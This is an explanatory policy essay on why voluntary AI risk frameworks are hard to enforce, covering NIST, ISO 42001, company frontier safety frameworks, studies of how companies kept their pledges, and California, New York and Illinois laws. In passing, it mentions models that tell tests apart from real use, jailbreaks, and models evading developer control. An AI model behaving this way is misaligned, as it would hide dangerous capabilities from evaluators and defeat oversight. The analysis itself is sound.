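# Voluntary AI risk frameworks: why they are hard to enforce and what makes a standard binding

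## What voluntary AI risk frameworks are and why they are voluntary

A voluntary AI risk framework is a published set of practices that companies can use to manage the risks of artificial intelligence but that no law requires them to follow. Government agencies and international standards bodies write some of these frameworks, and AI developers increasingly write their own. They address similar questions: who in a company is responsible for an AI system's risks, how staff should look for those risks, and what should happen when they find one.

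A standard is binding, by contrast, when someone outside the company can impose a consequence for breaking it, such as a fine or a ban on sale. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence on advanced AI written with guidance from more than 100 experts, found that most risk-management initiatives remain voluntary, although a few jurisdictions have begun to turn some practices into legal requirements.

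### The NIST framework

In January 2023, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a measurement and standards agency within the US Department of Commerce, released its *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)*. Any organization that builds or uses AI can apply the framework. Levy and Perl (2026) call it a "de facto global reference standard" in *Bounding the Black Box*, a proposal for certifying AI systems statistically.

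The framework sorts risk management into four functions. "Govern" covers policies, training and lines of responsibility across the organization. "Map" means establishing what a particular system is for, who will use it and whom it could harm. "Measure" means testing for the risks found during mapping and tracking them over time. "Manage" means deciding what to do about those risks, including whether to go ahead with the system. The functions divide into 19 categories and 72 subcategories. Each subcategory describes an outcome the organization should reach, usually in a sentence or two.

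Subcategory MAP 1.5, a typical item, reads "Organizational risk tolerances are determined and documented." Risk tolerance is the amount of risk an organization is willing to bear to achieve its objectives. A bank that screens loan applications with a model could meet this item by deciding what rate of wrongful refusals it will accept and recording that figure. NIST does not suggest one. Other items build on the bank's figure. Under MEASURE 2.6, the organization demonstrates that the system's remaining risk stays within its tolerance, and under MANAGE 1.3, it plans a response to its high-priority risks, with "accepting" among the listed options. A company with a high enough tolerance can satisfy all three items with a system that a more cautious company would have scrapped.

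Since 2023, NIST has supplemented the framework with a playbook of suggested tactics and a series of "profiles", which adapt the framework to one technology or sector. The profile for generative AI, released in July 2024, contains more than 400 suggested actions by Levy and Perl's count. A profile for operators of critical infrastructure was at the concept note stage in April 2026, according to NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* page. On December 9, 2026, NIST (2026) released a draft successor for public comment, titled "SI Risk Management Framework 2.0". The initials changed because President Trump ordered federal agencies in September to replace "artificial intelligence" with "superintelligence", as Giella (2026) reported in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*. The draft's diagram still shows govern, map, measure and manage.

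### ISO/IEC 42001

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) publish technical standards on subjects ranging from screw threads to information security. Their AI standard, ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Management system* (2023), was published in December 2023 and is usually called by its number, 42001. India adopted it unchanged as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Information Technology — Artificial Intelligence — Management System* (2024).

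A management system here means the set of policies, roles and processes through which an organization pursues its objectives, so the standard concerns the organization more than any one product. Its language is firmer than NIST's, with "shall" in nearly every clause. Clause 6.1.4, for example, requires an organization that wants to conform to assess how an AI system's deployment, intended use and foreseeable misuse could affect individuals, groups and societies, and to document the result. Clause 8.4 requires it to repeat the assessment at planned intervals and whenever someone proposes a significant change.

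An outsider could check whether such an assessment exists and when the company last updated it, but the company has discretion over how it responds to the findings. It sets the boundaries of its own management system and its own criteria for separating acceptable from unacceptable risks. An annex lists controls, meaning measures that modify a risk, but the company may leave controls out if it records a justification. It also decides which outsiders, if any, see the impact assessment. The company, or someone it appoints, conducts the internal audits that the standard requires. Companies can also hire an outside certifier to certify that they conform, but the standard doesn't require this. Its introduction describes adopting an AI management system as "a strategic decision for an organization". The standard's "shall" requirements therefore apply only to companies that have chosen to conform.

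### Frontier safety frameworks

A frontier safety framework is a document in which an AI developer states which model capabilities it treats as dangerous and what it will do about them. "Frontier" refers to the most capable models at a given time. Bengio and colleagues counted 12 companies that published or updated such a framework in 2025.

Under the typical requirement, if a model reaches a stated capability threshold, the developer applies stated safeguards before going further. In the clearest example, a developer tests before release whether its model could meaningfully help a novice make a biological weapon. If the tests cannot rule this out, the developer releases the model only with additional safeguards. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies did this with new models in 2025.

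An if-then commitment can be more exact than anything in the NIST framework, because it ties a specific finding to a specific action. But the developer sets the threshold, designs the test, judges whether the model has crossed the threshold, and writes any revisions to the commitment. An outsider who thinks the model has crossed the threshold can say so publicly but can do little else.

### Five conditions for a binding standard

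The three kinds of document differ in wording and authorship, and a single set of questions helps in comparing them with each other and with actual law. A standard has force over a company to the extent that it meets five conditions:

1. **A duty.** Some law, contract or order obliges the company to follow the standard.
2. **Testable content.** The text is specific enough that two competent people looking at the same evidence would usually agree on whether the company complied.
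3. **An independent check.** Someone whom the company does not control examines its conduct.
4. **A consequence.** A breach costs the company something.
5. **Power over the company.** The body that imposes the consequence can reach this particular company, including one based abroad.

American regulation of medical devices comes close to meeting all of these conditions. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) compares six arrangements for governing AI and gives its top rating for accountability to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regime for AI-based devices. Manufacturers must show that a device is safe and effective, and the FDA reviews their evidence before the device goes on sale. Afterwards, reports of harm go into a database, and the FDA can order label changes, issue recalls or withdraw its authorization. More than 1,250 AI-based devices had gone through this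 process by early 2025, so the conditions are workable for at least some kinds of AI, though most of those devices are narrow systems whose performance reviewers can still assess.

The NIST framework fails the first condition by design, since the agency wrote it for voluntary use. Adopting it also creates no duty to take a minimum set of actions. NIST lets users choose from the categories and subcategories according to their resources, and states that the actions "do not constitute a checklist". A company that says it follows the framework has therefore not promised anything definite, so it would be hard to show that it had broken its word.

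Only some of the framework's provisions can be tested, and most of those concern documentation. An inspector could establish whether a company has documented its risk tolerance or keeps an inventory of its AI systems. It would be harder to check compliance with GOVERN 4.1, under which policies should foster a "critical thinking and safety-first mindset". The inspector would also have no basis for rejecting a documented tolerance as too high, since the framework "does not prescribe risk tolerance".

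MEASURE 1.3, the nearest thing to an independent check, provides for regular assessments involving internal experts who were not front-line developers of the system "and/or independent assessors". The "and/or" means that a colleague from another team is enough. NIST recommends independent review to reduce bias and conflicts of interest, but companies file nothing with the agency.

The framework sets no consequences for companies that ignore it, and NIST has no power to investigate or fine them, whether they are in California or Shenzhen. More precise drafting alone would therefore not help much. Even with a precise numerical limit in every subcategory, a NIST framework would still lack a duty to comply, an outside check, a penalty and an enforcer. Those can come from elsewhere, though. A legislature or a customer can attach a penalty to a voluntary text, and several US states' AI laws already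 refer to NIST or to external standards in general.

### Why the documents are voluntary

The frameworks are voluntary partly because of who wrote them. NIST is not a regulator. Congress directed its work on the framework through the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, and the agency describes its goal under that act as offering "a resource" to organizations. ISO is a private body whose members are national standards organizations. It cannot require companies to adopt its standards, though a government can make them compulsory. AI companies can bind themselves by contract, but a policy document on a company's website is not ordinarily a contract.

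The science of measuring AI risk is also immature. NIST lists a lack of consensus on "robust and verifiable measurement methods" among the obstacles, and warns that measures can be oversimplified or gamed and that laboratory results may differ from what happens in use. Levy and Perl cite experiments by Stanovsky and colleagues in which small changes to a prompt's format that kept its meaning moved leading language models between refusing harmful requests and complying with them at rates of 5 to 20 percent. A model that passes a safety test in one format may therefore fail it in another. Bengio and colleagues add that testing before release has become harder because models more often distinguish a test from real use, so dangerous capabilities could go unnoticed.

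Levy and Perl contrast this with aviation, where a safety-critical function such as flight control must have a probability of failure no higher than one in a billion per hour. They point out that no major AI framework sets a numerical limit on acceptable risk or gives a method for verifying that a system meets it. They propose that a public authority first set an acceptable failure probability and the range of inputs over which it applies. Statistical software would then feed the system many slightly altered inputs and compute an upper bound on its failure rate, without needing access to the system's internals. On small aircraft collision-avoidance networks of about 300 neurons, the statistical estimates came within 1 percent of the exactly calculated values.

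That is encouraging for a braking system or a collision-avoidance system, but its relevance to frontier models is doubtful. The method assumes that certain confidence scores follow a normal distribution, if necessary after a transformation, and Levy and Perl concede that this does not hold everywhere. It also covers only failures that arise by chance. It does not measure what a malicious user could get out of a system, and malicious use is a large part of what frontier safety frameworks address.

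Methods for measuring AI risk are immature, which explains why these frameworks are vague better than it explains why they are voluntary. The European Union's AI Act is binding law even though, as Levy and Perl complain, it also has no quantitative threshold for acceptable risk. Legislators can impose duties that do not depend on measuring risk precisely, such as running tests, keeping records or reporting incidents. The US Congress has mostly not done so, which is a political choice.

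Companies also helped shape the frameworks. NIST developed its framework "in collaboration with the private and public sectors" through a process it calls consensus-driven, which included a formal request for information, three workshops, and public comment on a concept paper and two drafts. For a frontier safety framework, the company is the sole author. Consulting industry makes sense because companies hold much of the knowledge about how these systems fail. But a drafting process that seeks their agreement is unlikely to produce a risk limit that some of them would exceed, and they are unlikely to have lobbied for penalties against themselves.

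An executive order that President Biden signed in October 2023 briefly imposed safety-testing requirements on prominent AI developers in the United States. President Trump revoked it in January 2025, which Levy and Perl describe as a shift of federal policy toward competitiveness and innovation. Because Congress had not written the requirements into law, a new president could remove them without its approval. As of early 2026, Congress had still enacted no binding federal AI legislation.

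The administration has since welcomed pledges. *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'* (Compton, 2026) reports that technology executives signed a separate accord on September 29, 2026, the same day Trump signed the order renaming AI. Political Wire's *Trump Signs Order Renaming AI to 'Super Intelligence'* (2026) relayed a headline from the trade publication Deadline in which Trump praised the executives for a "morally binding" self-regulation pact. A moral obligation may well influence the people who signed, but it gives no one outside their companies the power to penalize them.

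### The case for voluntary rules and the case against

Supporters of voluntary rules usually argue first that such rules can be updated faster than laws. Fryc's *Incentives or Obligations?*, an analysis for the Future of Privacy Forum, a data policy think tank, describes AI as a technology that "changes faster than legislation can keep pace". A standards body or a company can revise a document without waiting for a parliamentary majority. This argument is stronger for company frameworks than for the NIST framework. Twelve companies issued or updated a frontier framework in a single year, but nearly four years separate the first version of the NIST framework from the draft of the second, which is not obviously faster than a legislature.

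NIST defends its approach as flexible. One text has to serve both a hospital buying a diagnostic tool and a laboratory training a frontier model, and NIST regards the acceptable level of risk as highly dependent on context. A uniform legal limit would be too lax for one or too strict for the other. This difficulty is real, but sector-specific rules such as the FDA's are one answer to it. It also does not justify exempting the few frontier companies from legal limits, since they are much more like each other than like hospitals.

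The strongest argument for voluntary frameworks seems to be that companies can try out different thresholds and tests, and a legislature can later write the ones that worked into law. This responds to what Bengio and colleagues call an "evidence dilemma", in which acting too early can entrench measures that do not work, while waiting for conclusive evidence can leave society exposed to serious harm. But someone has to find out which measures worked, and voluntary rules do not ensure that anyone will, especially when companies need not disclose what they did. When NIST published its framework in 2023, it left the evaluation of the framework's effectiveness to "future NIST activities" and encouraged users to evaluate their own results in the meantime.

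Critics object first that each company judges itself. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a policy paper calling for U.S. federal standards and outside examiners, argues that companies are "deciding for themselves which models are dangerous" and how much protection is enough, and that they too often put profit ahead of public safety. The paper contrasts this with weapons procurement, where the Pentagon stations staff in contractors' plants to watch the work as it happens.

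Rost reaches a similar verdict in a more academic analysis. He argues that accountability requires that outsiders can observe the conduct, that a competent body can demand reasons for it, and that the same body can impose consequences. Of the six arrangements he compared, he judges voluntary commitments by frontier laboratories to have the weakest institutional design, but he includes them because they govern the most capable AI systems. He acknowledges that the ratings are his own judgment, and six cases cannot show that weak design causes bad outcomes. The mismatch he identifies does not depend on the ratings, however. A regulator can recall narrow software for reading X-rays, while the most capable general-purpose models have been governed mainly by voluntary commitments.

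Competition makes self-judgment worse. Suppose two developers both promise three months of testing before each release. If one quietly cuts the testing to three weeks, it saves money and reaches customers first, which puts the developer that kept its promise at a disadvantage. Even managers who sincerely want to test may conclude that they would fall too far behind a rival that does not. A rule that binds both companies removes this pressure, so a careful company may have reason to want one.

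It removes the pressure only if the rule has teeth of the right size. A penalty deters when the chance of being penalized times its size exceeds what non-compliance saves:

*p* × *F* > *S*

Here *p* is the probability of a penalty, *F* its size and *S* the saving. If skipping a round of tests saves a company $20 million and the chance of a penalty is one in ten, the penalty must exceed $200 million to deter a company that considers only money. Under a purely voluntary framework, *F* is zero, and no amount of monitoring can make up for that. A company may still lose customers or staff through bad publicity, but nobody sets the size of that loss, and it depends on outsiders learning of the breach.

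## How far companies keep commitments that no one enforces

Researchers have tried to measure how often AI companies keep commitments when they face no penalty for breaking them. The fullest evidence concerns commitments made to the Biden White House. Seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Meta, signed in July 2023, eight more joined that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. All accepted essentially the same eight commitments, on subjects from testing models for dangerous capabilities to protecting children, and said they intended to keep them until regulations on the same issues came into force.

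### The White House commitments

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored all 16 companies. The team broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and checked whether documents each company had published by the end of 2024 showed that it had done what each indicator described. The team excluded press reports and leaks. Two members separately scored all 480 pairings of company and indicator, and the whole team settled any scores on which the two disagreed.

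One indicator covers the companies' promise of a "robust insider threat detection program" to help protect their model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, which a thief could use to run a copy. To earn the point, a company had to show that it ran such a program for its own models or AI services. Anthropic earned it because its frontier safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, mentions an insider risk program. Nvidia scored zero because it provides related services to clients but did not clearly disclose that it uses them internally. OpenAI also scored zero because no evidence of such a program was found. The weight security commitment has two other indicators, on secure storage and on limiting access to staff who need it. Of these, Anthropic met only the one on storage, which gave it two points out of three, or 67 percent, for the commitment.

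Across all indicators the average company scored 52 percent. OpenAI came top with 83 percent, or 25 of the 30 points, and Apple came last with 13 percent, though it had signed only five months before the cutoff. Wang and colleagues also report averages for each commitment:

| Commitment | Average score |
|---|---|
| Watermarking or labeling AI-generated audio and images | 92% |
| Public reporting on capabilities, limitations and safety | 64% |
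| Research on risks to society | 55% |
| Sharing information about risks with companies and governments | 53% |
| "Red-teaming", or attacking models to find their weaknesses | 35% |
| Helping to meet society's greatest challenges | 35% |
| Rewarding outsiders who report flaws | 34% |
| Securing model weights | 17% |

Eleven of the 16 companies scored zero on weight security, according to the abstract of Wang and colleagues' paper. But the paper's detailed table gives the data-analysis firm Palantir all three points. Using that score would cut the number of zeros to ten and raise the average to 23 percent, which would still leave weight security in last place.

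The method's main limit is that it counts only disclosed compliance, so a company with excellent security that publishes nothing about it gets the same zero as a company with no security at all. The paper acknowledges this, and also that only one of the eight commitments, the one on public reporting, included a pledge to disclose. For the others, it argues that judging companies by their disclosures is fair because they made the promises publicly and say they support transparency. It adds that each security indicator was met by at least one company, so the rest could probably reveal more without endangering their models.

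This reply is more convincing for some commitments than for others. Companies keep quiet about how they guard their weights partly for security, so the 17 percent is weak evidence of lax security. Silence is much harder to excuse on public reporting, where only five of the 16 companies published safety evaluations covering severe risks such as help with biological weapons. The commitment let companies withhold details that would be irresponsible to publish, but several of the other 11 had published evaluations that did not cover those risks.

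Other choices raised the scores. Anthropic's models did not produce images or audio, so it received all four watermarking points by default, as did Nvidia. Meta earned the point for protecting children through its partnerships with child-safety organizations, even though, according to the paper, encryption on its platform prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. The two scorers initially agreed 76 percent of the time, while random guessing on yes-or-no questions would produce agreement about half the time. The 52 percent is therefore a rough measure of how much compliance companies had demonstrated, and it could overstate or understate how much they complied.

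The study also cannot show that the commitments caused the good conduct it found. All 16 companies reported what their models can do, which the authors attribute to market forces. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had a standing arrangement to give the government non-public information about risks, which is unlikely to attract customers. Companies seem to have kept their commitments most reliably when doing so also helped them sell a product.

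### The Seoul commitments

At an international AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and several others joined later. Signatories promised to publish a frontier safety framework, which is a much easier promise to check. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) counted 12 companies that had published one and named six that had not, including Mistral AI of France and Zhipu AI of China.

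The researchers, who work at the research organization SaferAI, then assessed what the 12 documents commit each company to do. They used 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and gave more credit for "we will" than for "we may consider". In the 2026 revision of their December 2025 study, overall scores range from 8 percent for Cohere to 34 percent for Anthropic, with OpenAI at 33 percent and a median of 18 percent.

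Those totals are low partly because the criteria are demanding and, by the paper's own description, aspirational. Comparing the companies with each other is more informative. A company that copied the best of the 12 companies' provisions on every criterion would score 54 percent, three times the median. Most companies could therefore improve their frameworks a great deal by adopting provisions that others already have.

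Stelling and colleagues found some of the same gaps in nearly every framework. Almost no company commits to looking for kinds of risk it has not already listed. None states its risk tolerance as a combination of a harm's severity and likelihood. xAI, for example, specifies a harm (more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage from weapons of mass destruction or cyberattacks on critical infrastructure) but not the probability it would accept. Plans for preventing a loss of human control over AI systems scored especially low, with a median of 6 percent. Seven of the 12 frameworks contain nothing on internal audit, and no company promises to let outside evaluators write their reports without interference.

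These scores rate only what companies wrote, so a company that promises a test and skips it would outscore one that runs the test without promising to. The paper also discloses that SaferAI helped G42, an Emirati company that came third, write its framework. Neither problem undermines the finding most relevant to enforcement, that much of the frameworks' language is too loose for outsiders to tell whether a company has kept its commitments.

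### How commitments fail

Vague wording lets a company comply by doing very little. The White House signatories promised to reward outsiders for reporting weaknesses, or to include AI systems in their existing "bug bounty" programs, which pay people who find security flaws. A year later, Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* reported that Google, Microsoft and Meta had programs that technically qualified but excluded jailbreaks, which get a model to ignore its safety rules. Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher who assessed the companies, told the outlet that even a bounty excluding many model issues "arguably complies".

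Outside assessors disagreed about whether OpenAI's program covered issues with its models. According to Transformer, it excluded them, but Wang and colleagues, citing a 2023 OpenAI document, gave the company a point for including them. If careful readers can reach opposite conclusions about something this simple, a company has little reason to fear that anyone will prove a breach.

A more precise commitment can still fail if the company judges for itself whether a model has crossed a threshold. When Anthropic (2026) rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, it said its capability thresholds were far more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but those tests could not establish that the risk was high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were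 also ambiguous, and more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish. Anthropic says it applied the stricter safeguards as a precaution, but another company could have concluded from the same evidence that they were unnecessary.

A company can also rewrite a commitment that has become inconvenient. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* recounts that, in the original 2023 version of its policy, Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next capability level. Revisions in March and May 2025 kept a commitment to pause training, but Anthropic dropped the pledge in version 3.0, in February 2026, as Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported. The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it believes the whole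 industry should do. It also introduces a safety roadmap whose goals are public targets, not "hard commitments", and Anthropic will grade its own progress towards them. By July the policy had reached version 3.4, its fifth version in less than five months.

Anthropic's main stated reason is a collective action problem. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and the responsible ones would lose their ability to do safety research. It concedes that this situation "has not yet arisen". Anthropic also cites the ambiguity of its thresholds, a political climate hostile to regulation, and the difficulty of meeting the highest requirements alone. For example, a RAND report on protecting model weights calls the level of security meant to stop the most capable state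 hackers "currently not possible".

In April 2025, OpenAI moved persuasion out of its Preparedness Framework. Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, described this as no longer treating mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk. OpenAI wrote in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) that it wanted to concentrate on capabilities whose risks are plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either instantaneous or impossible to remedy. It said it would handle persuasion through its rules on model behavior, limits on political campaigning and investigations of misuse. Stelling and colleagues point out that OpenAI did not explain why the categories it excluded fail these criteria.

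The other change allows OpenAI to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI presented this as a response to shifts in the industry. It said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and check that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

Both companies have now made some of their safety measures depend on what their rivals do. Anthropic may well be right that pausing alone would not make the world safer, but Stelling and colleagues warn that under such provisions one company's lower standards can lower everyone else's. Anthropic writes in version 3.4 that third-party governance is probably the best way to implement its recommendations for the industry.

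Anthropic and OpenAI published their reasons, but xAI's changes were harder to explain. Its draft framework of February 2025 included specific capability thresholds, and in July it released Grok 4, which exceeded them on cyber evaluations. The final framework, released in August, dropped the thresholds. Stelling and colleagues found no clear justification for this or other changes, including the replacement of "would" with "may" throughout. Such revisions also distort counts of broken commitments, because a company that removes a commitment before it falls due never technically breaks it.

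xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, the document in which developers usually report test results, although Stelling and colleagues note that it had committed to sharing evaluation results. Outsiders noticed because the missing document would have been public, but skipped or rushed internal tests are harder to detect. The public learned from a Washington Post article that OpenAI had rushed through its testing of GPT-4o in one week. Transformer cited that article, along with a whistleblower's remark that the company had planned the launch party before knowing whether the model was safe.

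### What the commitments achieved

Some voluntary commitments did change what companies built. Anthropic says its policy led it to develop better classifiers, programs that screen users' messages and the model's answers and block material on chemical and biological weapons. It put the full set of stricter safeguards into use in May 2025, at what it calls reasonable cost, and reports that some other companies have adopted similar classifiers. This is the company's assessment of its own policy, but it is consistent with Bengio and colleagues' finding that several developers released new models with additional safeguards in 2025.

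A more demanding example came in August 2026. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes preliminary evidence that a forthcoming model, Astra, might have reached the framework's "Critical" level for cybersecurity. At that level, the framework requires safeguards during development as well as before release. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, training in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on the latest models it intended to deploy. It also kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold and expanded its monitoring, which used roughly 20 percent as much computing power as the work it monitored.

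OpenAI paused training partly because a model might have crossed a threshold in the company's own framework, and partly in response to a recent security incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI also decided for itself when training could resume. Still, the framework helped slow the company's most valuable work, which is more than a skeptic would expect when there is no penalty for breaking it. OpenAI said at the time that it would revise the framework again because the progress of its upcoming models called for a broader approach.

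Voluntary practices also spread from one company to another. Anthropic says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months of its first policy. The Seoul commitments spread the practice further. Wang and colleagues record that OpenAI and Anthropic also agreed to give the US AI Safety Institute, a government testing body, access to new models before release.

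GovAI describes company frameworks as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act. These laws have begun to require frontier developers to write and publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risks, and California can fine a company for violating its own framework. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework to explain how its practices align with Californian and European requirements, while keeping the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach.

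This is the strongest evidence for the view that voluntary rules can serve as a trial run for law. However, legislators most clearly adopted the practice of publishing a framework, and companies still write much of the content. The loose wording that Stelling and colleagues found therefore matters more now than when the frameworks were purely voluntary, because a regulator can hold a company to its own framework only to the extent that the text is definite.

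## State laws that make a developer's own safety framework a legal duty

California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law that requires the largest AI developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. In California, the first of the three to act, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024. He signed its successor, SB 53, in September 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). The California State Assembly's legislative analysis, *SB 53*, calls the law a "light-touch approach" that relies on transparency.

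New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act began as a tougher law. Governor Kathy Hochul objected that it imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity" and signed it in December 2025 after agreeing changes with legislators. In March 2026 she signed the amendments, which aligned the act with California's law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Illinois followed when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on July 6, 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026).

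### How the duty works

California's law, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 53*, begins by defining which companies it covers. A frontier model is a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, including both the original training run and later fine-tuning. Its developer is a large frontier developer if the company and its affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

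The law requires only large frontier developers to have a framework. A smaller company that trains an equally powerful model must still report serious incidents and publish some basic facts when it releases the model. But the penalty clause covers only large developers, so a well-funded startup with little revenue could ignore those duties without risking the fine.

A large developer must write a framework that covers ten topics and publish it on its website. The topics include the thresholds at which the developer considers a capability dangerous, the safeguards it applies, its use of outside assessors, the security of its model weights, and the risks of using its models internally. The developer must review the framework at least once a year. When it releases a new model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments, their results, and how far outside evaluators took part. Every three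 months, or on another reasonable schedule that it chooses, it must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use.

The law also requires the developer to "comply with" its framework, which is the main difference from the voluntary commitments of 2023 and 2024. Suppose a company's framework states that an outside laboratory will test every new model for help with biological weapons before release, and the company skips the test to meet a launch date. Before 2026, the company would have risked only bad publicity. Now the attorney general can sue for a civil penalty of up to $1 million without showing that the model harmed anyone. Claiming to have run the test would be a second violation, because the law also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about compliance. Statements made reasonably and in good faith are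 exempt.

Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

All three laws concern "catastrophic risk", which they define by the size of the harm and its cause. The model must materially contribute to the harm by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by committing a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by evading the control of its developer or user. The table gives the size of harm required and the other main terms. Its New York and Illinois entries follow the statutory texts, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

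| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers with full duties | Model trained with more than 10^26 operations and revenue above $500 million | Same as California | Same as California |
| Catastrophic risk | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in one incident | Same as California | Same as California |
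| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one | Same as New York |
| Starting date | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027, but January 1, 2028 for the framework |

Levi and colleagues give different thresholds for New York (100 people and $100 million in computing costs), but neither figure appears in the amended statute. The amendments also cut New York's penalties. The original act allowed up to $10 million for a first offense and $30 million for later ones, according to IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*.

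From January 2027, New York and Illinois also bar large developers from developing, deploying or operating frontier models there unless they have filed a statement naming their owners and contacts and paid their share of the cost of running the law. This resembles a license, but the statement contains nothing about whether the model is safe. The penalty for failing to file is $1,000 a day plus any unpaid charges.

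### What counts as a breach

The central weakness of these laws is that the company decides what to promise in its framework. SB 53 lists topics that a framework must cover but sets no minimum standard for any of them. For example, a developer must describe how it "approaches" using third parties to assess risk, but no provision requires it to use any.

SB 53 gives companies a reason to write their frameworks vaguely. Suppose one company writes that an outside laboratory will test each model before release, while another writes that it may seek outside input where appropriate. If both release a model without outside testing, the attorney general has a simple case against the first and almost none against the second. xAI made the kind of edit that the law rewards in August 2025, before SB 53 took effect, when it replaced "would" with "may" throughout its framework.

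A developer can also withdraw a promise. SB 53 requires a developer that materially changes its framework to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, but nobody has to approve the justification. A developer could therefore drop a pledge to pause development, as Anthropic did in February 2026, and comply with the law by publishing the new framework and its reasons on time.

It is also unclear which documents bind a company that has several. SB 53 defines a framework as "documented technical and organizational protocols" for managing catastrophic risk. OpenAI, for example, has both its Frontier Governance Framework and the older Preparedness Framework. An attorney general could argue that both fit the definition. OpenAI could reply that it published only one to comply with the law.

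The attorney general has some ways to challenge a vague framework. SB 53 penalizes failure to publish a "compliant document", so a framework that ignored one of the ten topics would probably be a violation. A framework that covered a topic in one empty sentence would be harder to challenge, because the law does not specify how much detail is enough. In New York, frameworks must describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" each topic, and a new office within the state's Department of Financial Services can issue rules to implement the act. SB 53 gives no California agency comparable power over the content of frameworks.

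SB 53 also leaves open how to count violations. If a framework promises 20 tests and the company skips them all, a court could find one violation, fined up to $1 million, or 20, fined up to $20 million in total. The count matters because the maximum fine for one violation is less than 0.2 percent of the annual revenue of any company that could have to pay it.

In the earlier example of a skipped round of tests, only a penalty above $200 million would deter the company. Under California's cap, the attorney general would have to prove more than 200 separate violations to exceed that figure. Under the New York and Illinois scale, 68 would be enough. A lawsuit by a state would also bring bad publicity, which would probably deter most companies more than the fine.

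The chance of a penalty also depends on whether anyone outside the company learns of the breach. Neither California nor New York requires an outside inspection, though Illinois will require an annual independent audit from 2028. Companies may redact their published documents to protect trade secrets or security if they describe and justify the redactions. Employees are therefore the most likely source of evidence.

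SB 53 prohibits retaliation against employees who report dangers or violations. If an employee shows that a report contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. But this protection covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Winshell (2025) reports in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards that critics had sought. An engineer in another department who discovers a skipped test must rely on California's general whistleblower law, which SB 53 leaves in place. New York's amended act contains no whistleblower provisions.

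### The case for starting with disclosure

Defenders of these laws see them as a way to learn what stricter rules should require. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace report, presents SB 53 as a response to the "evidence dilemma" that Bengio and colleagues describe. On this view, companies hold most of the technical expertise, so the state lets them design their own risk management but makes them disclose the evidence behind it. Government bodies then check the companies' claims, and legislators use what they learn. The report calls SB 53 a "critical first step" but says it should not be the last. It lists how detailed frameworks should be among the choices California makes in implementing the law.

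The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), by John Bailey, reaches a similar conclusion, calling mandated transparency "the right starting point" for such a fast-changing technology. The two institutions' agreement is some evidence that the approach appeals to people with different views on regulation, but weaker evidence that it works, since both reports appeared within a year of the first law taking effect. Since the Carnegie report, one of its writers has also joined Anthropic, another has joined California's Office of Emergency Services, and an adviser has joined OpenAI, all of which have a stake in the law.

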